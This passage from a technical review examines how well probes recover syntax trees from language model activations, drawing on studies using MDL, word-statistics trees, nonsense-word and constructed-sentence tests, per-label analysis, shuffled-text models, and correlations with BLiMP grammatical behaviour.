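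Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. They argue that memorising is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't have to be bad at it. Control tasks also remove the ambiguity that makes the real task depend on context, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Because a control task gives each word one fixed label, the best solution is a lookup table.

That leaves probes to measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues' own results depend on this. In Basque, their estimate of the mutual information with parts of speech was lower for BERT than for the fixed vectors, by 2% of the total uncertainty. The true value can't be lower for BERT, because BERT's activations determine the words. The probes had too little data to learn the best way to read the activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may reveal whether information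 is in a form that later processing can readily use, but they leave others to define ease of extraction.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a definition based on data compression. Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe to predict them. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

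In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y)}$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> is the size of the first batch, *K* is the number of possible labels and *B* is the number of batches. A probe trained on all the batches before *b* gives the correct label *y* the probability *p*<sub>*b*−1</sub>(*y*). The total is small if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. A second version directly counts the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

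Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. The probe had to convey about 950,000 labels, which would take around 5,100 kilobits without any learning.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
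| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The probe on the word vectors was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but it needed many more bits to encode them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Eight were more accurate with the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

They also measured the labels of dependency links, which took 175 kilobits to encode with ELMo's word vectors, 106 after those vectors had passed through a layer with random weights, and 74 with the trained first layer. About two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from mixing information between words, which requires no knowledge of English beyond the word vectors, and the rest came from training.

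Description length measures how easily a probe can extract labels from the activations, but it doesn't identify what information the probe uses. If word order is easy to read from the activations and predicts most subjects, the subject labels will compress well even if the activations contain no grammatical relations.

### Trees built from word statistics

Words that often occur together are an obvious correlate of grammar. "Ravens" makes "flew" more likely, and the two are often subject and verb. A model trained to predict words has to learn such associations, so its tree-like geometry might be a map of them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the strength of an association:

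$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

In *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, Futrell, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested whether words linked by a dependency have stronger associations than other pairs. They used a parser to produce dependency trees for 320 million words of English web text, then compared linked pairs with unlinked pairs the same distance apart. They also shuffled the heads and dependents, which should reduce the mutual information (the average PMI over pairs) to zero.

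It didn't reach zero for individual words, which showed that even 320 million words were too few for a reliable estimate. The estimates settled when the team replaced words with parts of speech or with clusters of similar words. In both cases, linked pairs had higher mutual information than unlinked ones. However, an automatic parser supplied the trees, and if it tended to link familiar pairs in doubtful cases, it would have exaggerated the effect.

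Futrell and colleagues also give a reason to expect the result. Dependency grammar assumes that a word's head largely explains where the word can occur. If linguists choose heads by that standard, the best trees have the highest mutual information between heads and dependents.

Linking a sentence's most strongly associated words doesn't necessarily recover its tree. In "The doctor told the nurse that the patient slept", "doctor", "nurse" and "patient" are closely associated, but the tree doesn't link any of them directly to another. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, an early attempt at this approach, describes an algorithm for finding the dependency structure with the highest total mutual information. Mutual information, like distance, is symmetric, so it can't show which of two linked words is the head.

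Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used language models to estimate associations within a particular sentence. They hid one word, *w<sub>i</sub>*, and recorded the probability that the model gave it. Then they hid a second word, *w<sub>j</sub>*, as well and measured how much the first word's probability changed:

$$\mathrm{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid \text{sentence without } w_i)}{p(w_i \mid \text{sentence without } w_i \text{ and } w_j)}$$

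In "That theory is realistic", for instance, the score for "theory" and "realistic" is high if "realistic" becomes much less likely when "theory" is hidden too. For each of 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank's development section, the team built the tree with the highest total score and compared it with the annotated tree.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Share of links between non-adjacent words recovered (%) |
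|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 22 | 10 |
| Chain | 49 | 0 |
| Word2Vec (fixed word vectors) | 39 | 19 |
| BERT-large | 47 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 24 |
| XLNet-base | 45 | 25 |

None of the models did better than the chain. BERT-large's score came mostly from links between neighbours, and on longer links it was barely better than chance. Using parts of speech instead of words didn't help, and the top score was 48%. Results were similar in other languages, where multilingual BERT scored slightly above the chain in German (46% against 42%) and below it in Korean (49% against 58%).

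By contrast, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered 82.5% of links from BERT-large's activations, on a different section of the same treebank. About 49% of the links there join adjacent words. Even if the probe found all of those, it must have recovered at least about two-thirds of the longer ones. The tree in the activations therefore reflects more than which words most help BERT predict each other.

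More complicated statistical explanations are still possible. The structural probe learned from about 40,000 annotated sentences, whereas Hoover and colleagues' method used no annotation and reduced each pair of words to a single number. A trained probe could combine word associations with word order and word class, and do much better than it could with any one of these cues.

The low scores also don't show that the models lack syntax. Hoover and colleagues tested a recurrent network that had been trained both to predict words and to reconstruct syntax trees. Its association trees scored 45%, against 44% for an ordinary recurrent network. A model can represent a syntactic link between two words without those words being each other's best predictors. In "The two keys are old", hiding "keys" does little to make "are" less likely, because "two" still shows that the subject is plural.

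### Regular geometry from co-occurrence

Co-occurrence can produce very regular geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves this for word embedding models such as Word2Vec, which learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. In language models, the vectors for months form a circle, those for years form a curve, and a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from their vectors. All three patterns also appear in the simpler embedding models.

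The proof starts from a table that is approximately the PMI of every pair of words. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The main axes of variation in such a table are always waves. If associations fade smoothly with time, the largest are the two waves that complete one cycle per year, which place month *m* at

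$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

up to an overall scale. These points form a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the entries for pairs of months from a table based on English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year influences a large part of the table.

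None of Karkada and colleagues' cases is syntactic, and their proof doesn't carry over directly to syntax trees. The distance between two months in the year is fixed, but whether two words are syntactically linked depends on the sentence. An embedding model gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so it can't represent this variation, and Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered few links from such vectors. Karkada and colleagues also say that the geometry of hierarchical concepts remains unexplained. But co-occurrence might still account for part of the polar pattern if it groups words by part of speech.

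### Rebuilding activations from features

One way to separate correlated features is to reverse the usual probe and predict the model's activations from the features. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Decodability* with a linear regression they call an "encoding probe". They remove some features and measure how much the error increases, where the error is the share of variance in the activations that the regression fails to explain. If syntactic features improve the prediction only because they correlate with word identity, removing them should make no difference while word identity is still included.

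Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base's representations of about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The lexical features were FastText word vectors. The syntactic features were each word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and position, along with the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence. Removing either group of features increased the error, and removing the lexical features increased it more. Two related models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that syntactic and lexical features contribute independently.

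This shows that word identity alone doesn't explain why syntax is decodable, but the syntactic feature group includes word position and sentence length. Some or all of the group's contribution could come from word order or from parts of speech that depend on context. A sharper test would remove only the dependency labels and tree depths. The features also don't include the identity of each word's head, so the experiment provides little evidence about the links between words and their heads.

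Words may appear to matter more than syntax partly because more numbers describe them. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size.

The encoding probe also shows that a feature can be easy to decode while accounting for very little of an activation. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds, but removing those sounds from the encoding probe barely increased its error. A syntax tree might likewise account for little of an activation and still be important, since a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output.

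### Does a statistical origin rule out structure?

A geometric pattern that comes from statistics can still be grammatical structure. A language model learns everything from the statistics of its training text, so if a statistical origin disqualified a pattern, no experiment could show that a model had learned grammar.

The months show why the inference fails. Their circle comes from co-occurrence, but that doesn't prevent it from representing the calendar, because the co-occurrences have this form as a result of how the time of year affects what people write about. The circle also remains when the counts for pairs of months are removed, so it reflects something that many different statistics have in common. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such circular geometry for addition, for example to work out which month is five months after November.

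Grammar could play the same role for syntax as the time of year does for the months. Grammar affects which words occur together and in what order, so a model could encode it by learning those statistics. If grammar shapes text, we would expect linked words to have high mutual information, so the fact that they do isn't evidence against grammatical structure in the model.

The model could also have learned only the correlates. Testing this requires sentences in which the correlates and the grammar link different words. Hoover and colleagues give the examples "I see that the crows retreated" and "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated". In both, "crows" comes just before "retreated", but it is the subject of that verb only in the first. A code for neighbouring or associated words would link the two words in both sentences, while a grammatical code would link "retreated" to "mongoose" in the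 second. Tests with nonsense words follow the same logic by removing familiar word pairs, and tests with models trained on shuffled text do so by removing normal word order.

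## Which links the probes recover and which they miss

Five kinds of link make up about half (23,561) of the 47,332 links that Vigneaux and colleagues scored in the Penn Treebank's test section: links to prepositions, links from prepositions to their objects, determiners, subjects, and nouns that modify other nouns. Clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised him", account for 20, so a probe that missed all of them would lose only 0.04 points of UUAS.

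An average score is therefore a poor test of abstraction. Abstraction requires a probe to recover subject links about equally well whatever the words, distance or depth. Researchers have checked this by replacing the words with nonsense, constructing sentences in which distance and depth vary separately, and scoring each label on its own.

### Nonsense words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on text like Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", in which a reader can tell that "the slithy toves" are several things with some quality without knowing what a tove is. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented words. "The cat chases the mouse" might become "The drusk ploofs the smabe". Each invented word had the part of speech and grammatical form of the word it replaced,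 so the annotated tree stayed the same.

They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), and tested them on both versions of the test set. They scored the structural probe by how well its distances correlated with tree distances. The perceptron probe has the same set of weights to train, but it is trained to produce the correct spanning tree instead of the correct distances. They scored it by UUAS.

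With nonsense words, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but the probe still beat every baseline. On BERT, it scored 20.4 points higher than a probe that received only a fixed vector for each word and the word's position in the sentence.

The structural probe did worse. Its strongest baseline gave all sentences of a given length the same tree, regardless of their words. That tree was built from the links most common at that length in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline in correlation fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

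A baseline that ignores words can do so well because there are few possible unlabelled trees. Five words can form only 125 different undirected trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding heads and one of 36 labels for each link raises the number to just over a billion. Maudslay and Cotterell note that this makes such biases harder to exploit, which is a reason to prefer labelled scores like the polar probe's.

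They conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the weakness might be in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few invented words for that.

Invented words differ from real ones in tokenization as well as meaning. Models often split an unfamiliar word into several tokens, and in those cases Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first token's activation. In GPT-2, that activation contains nothing from the rest of the word, including any ending that marks it as a plural or a verb. In BERT and RoBERTa, information from the ending can reach the first token. This may be part of why GPT-2 did worst.

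Arps and colleagues avoided the problem by making their nonsense sentences from real words, and the drop was much smaller. In English, the share of words that the labelled probe assigned to the right head fell by 3.6 points for RoBERTa and GPT-2, 3.8 for multilingual BERT and 5.5 for mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The largest drop in any of the five languages was 12.6 points, for mGPT in Arabic.

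Even these figures may overstate the effect of meaning. Human judges rated only 78% of a small sample of the English nonsense sentences as grammatical, so broken grammar could account for some of the lost accuracy. The two studies used different probes and mostly different models, so their drops aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast suggests that much of the 15.4-point drop came from unfamiliar word forms rather than the loss of sensible meaning.

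Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the neurons that matter for hierarchically structured English overlap substantially with those that matter for nonsense-word versions. Semantic cues remain a common confound in probing, however. *Derivational Probing* lists them among its limitations and suggests "Jabberwocky" sentences as a future control.

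On the whole, the probes recover the links reasonably well regardless of which words are used, at least when those words appeared in the model's training data. But a probe that relied on word order and part of speech would do so too.

### Sentences built to separate distance from depth

In ordinary text, links that span many words also tend to occur in long, complicated sentences, so it is hard to tell which property causes an error. For their 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences from small grammars with a shared vocabulary. They used three designs, each with one to three levels of nesting, and added simple sentences with adverbs as filler.

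| Design | Example | What changes with more material |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | The main subject and verb move apart, with more attractors between them |
| Centre-embedded | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | The outer subject and verb move apart, while the innermost pair stays adjacent but sits deeper in the tree |
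| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | The tree gets deeper, but every subject stays next to its verb |
| Filler | The mouse quickly and silently moves | The subject and verb move apart with no attractor between them |

They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Llama 2, Mistral and BERT-large, using only the English Web Treebank, then measured how often the spanning tree contained the link between a subject and its verb. They also scored the treebank's own test sentences, grouping the links by linear distance, depth and surprisal. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it, and equals −log *p* for a word the model gives probability *p*.

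Distance reduced accuracy the most. In the filler sentences, a distance of three words lowered it by about 40 percentage points, even though there was no other noun for the verb to link to. Every word has to join the spanning tree, so if "mouse" doesn't link to "moves", it must link to another word, perhaps the adverb beside it.

The loss is about ten times what the English probes lost when Arps and colleagues exchanged the words. It is also a more serious failure of abstraction, because "mouse" is the subject of "moves" in the same sense with or without the adverbs. As distance grew, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the polar probe relied less on surface cues because it also learned the labels.

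Accuracy on treebank text also fell as the head of a link lay deeper in the tree, and at a depth of 10 the probes did no better than raw activations with no fitted map. Most trees are much shallower than that, so the probes would have had few examples at that depth to learn from.

The centre-embedded sentences isolate depth better. "Fox" and "protects" stay next to each other however many clauses surround them, yet the probes recovered this innermost link less often as the nesting increased. Raw activations did just as well as the probes here, probably because the two words are adjacent. But each extra clause also adds a noun and a verb, and the verbs come together at the end ("protects chases moves"), so a probe could fail because of the extra words rather than the depth.

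Within a single centre-embedded sentence, the pattern reverses. The innermost subject and verb are the most deeply embedded pair but also the closest together, and the probes recovered them more often than the outer pairs. Distance therefore affects recovery more than depth does when the two conflict.

In right-branching sentences, where every subject is beside its verb, accuracy declined with depth but recovered somewhat at the end, so it was lowest for the clauses in the middle. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this with human memory for lists, which is better for the first and last items. A more mundane explanation is that the probe could mistakenly link words in a middle clause to words in clauses on both sides, while a clause at either end has other clauses on only one side.

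### One noun in the way

A single prepositional phrase can lead the polar probe to produce a wrong tree. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered right ones.

A probe that links the verb to both nouns always misses a true link. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the annotated tree links "mouse" to "moves" and "cat" to "mouse". If the probe also links "cat" to "moves", the three links form a loop, which a spanning tree can't contain, so the probe must omit the link between the two nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe also tended to miss the link between the preposition and its noun. A score that counts only the link between subject and verb would still treat this sentence as a success.

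The probe recovered the right subject less often when the attractor was congruent (had the same grammatical number as the subject), as in "The keys to the cabinets". A singular "cabinet" caused fewer errors. Replacing the verb with an ungrammatical form also increased the errors.

The congruence effect suggests that the verb is drawn to a nearby noun that matches it in number. If so, the geometry reflects some grammatical information, since proximity alone would give the same result for "cabinet" and "cabinets". But an abstract code for subjects would not depend on the attractor's number, because "cabinets" is inside a prepositional phrase and can't be the subject whether or not it matches the verb.

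BERT-large, whose activations also reflect later words, made this mistake somewhat less often than Llama 2 and Mistral.

These results also qualify the 2024 polar study's finding of stable layouts in nested sentences. The spanning tree depends on which word is nearest to the verb, and small shifts can change that even when the layout looks stable in a plot.

### Is the weakness structural or statistical?

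Surprisal barely affected recovery. On treebank text, accuracy was almost the same for predictable and unpredictable words. In constructed sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the head was more surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which links the polar probe would recover, and found that distance and depth were much better predictors than surprisal.

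They conclude that probes are sensitive mainly to structural and not to statistical properties. The claim about statistical properties is too broad, because surprisal is only one statistic. It describes each word separately and doesn't measure how often two words occur together or how often links of a certain length occur in the training sentences. A probe could ignore surprisal and still depend heavily on either of these frequencies.

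The first half is doubtful as well. Unlike tree depth, linear distance is a property of the word string, and one can measure it without knowing any grammar. The paper's abstract calls it "a superficial property". The experiments show that the probes are biased towards nearby words and, to a lesser extent, have trouble with deep trees.

Their finding does support a narrower prediction, that probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long links. The small performance drops that Arps and colleagues measured are consistent with this prediction.

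Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible causes for the bias, including the training data. Most links in the English Web Treebank are short, and links between neighbours are especially common, so a probe can reduce its error by learning that neighbours are usually linked. But both probes learned from the same sentences, and the polar probe loses accuracy more slowly, which shows that the training objective matters too.

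Alternatively, the models may encode syntax along a curved surface, which any linear map would distort. The gains Chen and colleagues made on longer links with their hyperbolic probe fit this idea, though they could have other causes.

The language model itself may also fail to encode the tree correctly. Or the isolated sentences may give it too little context, in which case a suitable prompt before each sentence might improve the activations. The constructed sentences are odd, such as "the teacher below some friends around some bakers plays".

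The experiments don't separate these causes. Training a probe on sentences with a balanced mix of short and long links would at least test the first, and Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend training future probes on controlled sentences. Until someone does this, the errors are evidence against the claim that current probes have found an abstract code, though the models may still have one.

### Recovery by label

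Vigneaux and colleagues looked for the same weaknesses in natural text by calculating UUAS, the share of links that a structural probe recovers, separately for each dependency label. They tested BERT-base, two later relatives of BERT (DeBERTa and ModernBERT), GPT-2 and GPT-J on the Penn Treebank, using an older set of about forty labels.

The probes recovered some labels much better than others. Fixed expressions, such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies", and the auxiliaries of passive verbs ("was chased") were among the easiest to recover. Both usually link adjacent or nearly adjacent words. Among the arguments of verbs and prepositions, the probes recovered clausal subjects least well, while recovery of subjects, direct objects and the complements in phrases like "wants to leave" followed a similar pattern across layers. The ranking of labels was similar in all five models.

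For most labels, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of linear distance. Accuracy dropped about as much from one word to two as from four to eight, so each additional word lowered accuracy less as the link got longer. In BERT-base, this line explained a median of 78% of the variation in accuracy with distance within a label. In the other models, the median ranged from 59% for DeBERTa to 75% for GPT-2.

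An exception is the link from a verb to a clause that completes it, as between "said" and "rose" in "The company said that profits rose". These links span the widest range of distances in the treebank, and a tenth of them cover 17 words or more. Yet probing BERT-base recovered the long ones about as well as the short ones, so linear distance does not always prevent recovery. However, verbs like "said" are very common in the *Wall Street Journal*, and a probe may find these links partly because so few different verbs take part in them.

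The labels also fell into groups that a linguist would recognise. Vigneaux and colleagues clustered labels that had similar curves of accuracy against distance. In BERT-base, one large cluster contained mainly labels for words that modify nouns or have a grammatical function, such as determiners. Another contained mainly labels for links with verbs as heads, including a smaller group for links that join one clause to another. The other models showed a similar division, with somewhat more mixing.

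Neither the probe nor the clustering was given linguistic classes, so the division must come from how the probe treats different links. This doesn't show that the activations encode those classes. Determiners attach to nearby nouns and come from a small vocabulary, whereas clauses attach to distant verbs and vary widely. Labels that are similar in distance and variety could have similar curves without sharing a grammatical code.

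### How varied the heads are

To measure such differences, Vigneaux and colleagues calculated how diverse the heads of each label are. Ordinary entropy, a common measure of diversity, treats all words as equally different, so a label whose heads are "cat" and "dog" gets the same score as one whose heads are "cat" and "decide". The second label should be harder for a probe to recover, because the probe works with vectors, and similar words have vectors that are close together.

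Similarity-aware entropy takes this into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \, \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy} \, p(y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of a label's links that have *x* as their head. *Z<sub>xy</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the vectors for *x* and *y*, with negative values set to zero. Each word has a similarity of 1 to itself. If different words had zero similarity, the formula would reduce to ordinary entropy.

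The similarities below are invented, and each head in a row is equally frequent.

| Heads | Similarity between different heads | Ordinary entropy (bits) | Similarity-aware entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, decide | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 |
| cat, dog, horse, mouse | 0.8 | 2 | 0.23 |

For "cat" and "dog", the inner sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and −log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 is about 0.15. Four animals count as far less diverse than one animal and one verb.

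Vigneaux and colleagues then predicted the accuracy of the 42 labels from three quantities, giving more weight to labels with more links. For BERT-base, the result was:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.045 - 0.082\,H - 0.252\,m + 0.163\,s$$

where *m* is the average logarithm of a label's linear distances and *s* is their standard deviation. Together, the three quantities explained 74% of the variation between labels. An extra bit of head diversity goes with a loss of about 8 percentage points. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling every distance goes with a loss of about 17. The positive sign of *s* means that, for the same average, labels with more widely spread distances do better. Vigneaux and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of short links among them.

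The pattern held in all five models. The last row of the table is a model that learned from sentences with shuffled words.

| Model | Best UUAS (%) | Variation explained (%) | Effect of head diversity | Effect of distance | Effect of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 74 | −0.082 | −0.252 | +0.163 |
| DeBERTa | 78.8 | 61 | −0.067 | −0.226 | +0.186 |
| ModernBERT | 76.2 | 70 | −0.056 | −0.216 | +0.103 |
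| GPT-2 | 77.6 | 74 | −0.076 | −0.218 | +0.143 |
| GPT-J | 78.3 | 75 | −0.069 | −0.193 | +0.125 |
| RoBERTa, shuffled training text | 9.3 | 20 | +0.014 | −0.002 | −0.060 |

The effect of spread was not statistically significant for ModernBERT. The word similarities came from fastText, whose vectors are independent of the models studied. Using BERT's own activations instead gave almost the same result.

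Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction. A grammatical rule applies in the same way to very different words, so a model that had fully learned the rule should not do worse when the words are more varied. They suggest that a model's ability to identify a relation depends on the particular words it learned from rather than on abstract syntactic properties.

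That claim is stronger than a correlation across 42 labels can support. Labels with diverse heads may be inherently harder. A preposition can attach to a noun or to a verb, and in "She saw the man with the telescope" even a person can't tell which is right. Prepositional links therefore have varied heads and are hard to place, even for a model with perfect knowledge of grammar. Comparing the probe's accuracy on each label with a good parser's would show how much of the effect comes from the labels themselves.

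The diversity of the dependents had no significant effect. In a subject link the noun is the dependent, so this result weakly supports the claim that subjects are encoded the same way whatever the noun. But with so few labels, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

### A model trained on shuffled sentences

The shuffled model in the table comes from Sinha, Jia and colleagues' *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). They trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after randomly reordering the words of each sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. The model could still learn which words occur in the same sentence, but hardly anything about their order.

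Vigneaux and colleagues used it as a control. If the effects of distance and head diversity came from the treebank or the accuracy measure, they should appear with any model. They did not appear in the control. UUAS dropped to 9.3%, accuracy hardly changed with distance, and fixed expressions went from among the best labels to among the worst.

The control's 9.3% is less informative than it looks, because random trees have no pattern to explain and guessing would achieve the same score. A sentence of *n* words has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, and a tree uses *n* − 1 of them, so a tree drawn uniformly at random contains any given link with probability 2/*n*. The development section has 33,686 links in 1,700 sentences, or about 21 words per sentence, which gives an expected score of about 9.5%.

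The chain would have been a useful additional control. Because it links only neighbouring words, its accuracy falls steeply with distance, although it contains no grammar. A decline with distance therefore doesn't show that a model has learned syntax, even if the decline is absent in a model trained on shuffled text.

The shuffled model's score is also surprisingly low. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 26.8% of links from word vectors without any context, and the shuffled model has both word vectors and information about position. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear regression to predict a word's place in a normal sentence from the shuffled model's activations. It explained 60% of the variation, compared with 68% for the model trained on normal text and 3% for one that received no position information.

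Some of this knowledge is a side effect of how the text was shuffled. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the parts of a long word stayed together and in order. The model could learn from these parts that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

A structural probe should be able to use such information to do better than random trees. However, Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the model, and an error in matching the model's activations to the treebank's words would also produce a score near chance. Nothing in their study suggests this happened, but the measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

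Sinha and colleagues themselves got much higher scores from the same model with a parser-like probe. The table shows the share of words in the Penn Treebank's test section that a linear version of this probe and a neural-network version assigned to the right head. The last column shows how often each model preferred the correct verb form in sentences with attractors, where guessing would give 50%.

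| Training text | Right head, linear probe (%) | Right head, neural probe (%) | Right verb form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The model in the last row was trained on a stream of words in their usual proportions, with no real sentences, so it can't have learned grammar. Yet the neural probe found the right head for 80% of words. Most of that score must come from the probe, which learned to parse from 40,000 annotated sentences and needed little from the model beyond each word's identity and position. The verb forms separate the models far more clearly than this probe does.

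So a parser-like probe recovers too much structure from the shuffled model, while the structural probe of Vigneaux and colleagues recovers suspiciously little. The most useful comparison is between links of different lengths. Ravishankar and colleagues trained the simpler bilinear probe used by Hewitt and Liang on the English Web Treebank and measured its accuracy at each linear distance. The shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words, so learning from real word order made more difference to longer links. A probe can miss many of these longer links and still have a respectable average accuracy.

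## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 open models and found no clear sign that those with more accurate syntax trees in their activations make fewer grammatical mistakes. One might expect such a link if models rely on these trees.

The models have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral. Seven use the words on both sides of each word, as BERT does. Four are versions of T5, which processes the whole input text before generating its output.

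### A score for behaviour and a score for the tree

The measure of behaviour was BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs. It has 67 test suites of 1,000 pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena by the team's count. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina. (acceptable)
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina. (unacceptable)

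A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average. For models that process text from left to right, a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For the other models, the team hid each token in turn and combined the probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens.

To score the trees, Agarwal and colleagues trained the structural probe, its orthogonal variant and a head-word probe on the Penn Treebank, using trees from an automatic parser. The head-word probe uses distances to choose a head for each word, and its score is the share of words with the right head. Before training, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word meaning. After training, they applied each model's best probes to the acceptable BLiMP sentences.

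Some models have more informative activations in general, which could raise both the probe score and the BLiMP score and produce a correlation unrelated to syntax. To measure this general quality, the team trained a control probe to predict distances between GloVe word vectors, which don't change with context. The probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so it couldn't succeed by learning word classes. In a test on 500 words in ten sentences each, its output for a given word hardly varied between sentences, which confirmed that it discarded context.

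The team then fitted a regression across the 32 models, with and without the control:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, (\text{syntax score}) + \beta_2 \, (\text{control score}) + \text{error}$$

If the syntax probe predicts behaviour only because some models have better activations overall, its slope *β*<sub>1</sub> should shrink towards zero once the control is included. But the control is a narrow measure of quality, because a model could preserve the meanings of single words well and still combine them poorly.

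### No significant fit overall

The table shows how well each probe by itself predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Adjusted *R*² estimates the share of the variation in accuracy that a probe explains. It includes a penalty for chance fits, so it can fall below zero. The control appears twice because the team trained it at the best layers for two of the syntax probes.

| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
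|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntax probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The only significant result came from a probe that uses no syntactic information. For the structural probe, a UUAS score ten points higher was associated with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher, or 1.1 points with the control included.

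When the phenomena were analysed separately, syntax probe scores significantly predicted grammatical behaviour only for anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" rather than "herself". The adjusted *R*² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe. Neither probe's scores significantly predicted subject–verb agreement, which seems to depend much more directly than anaphor agreement does on knowing which words are linked.

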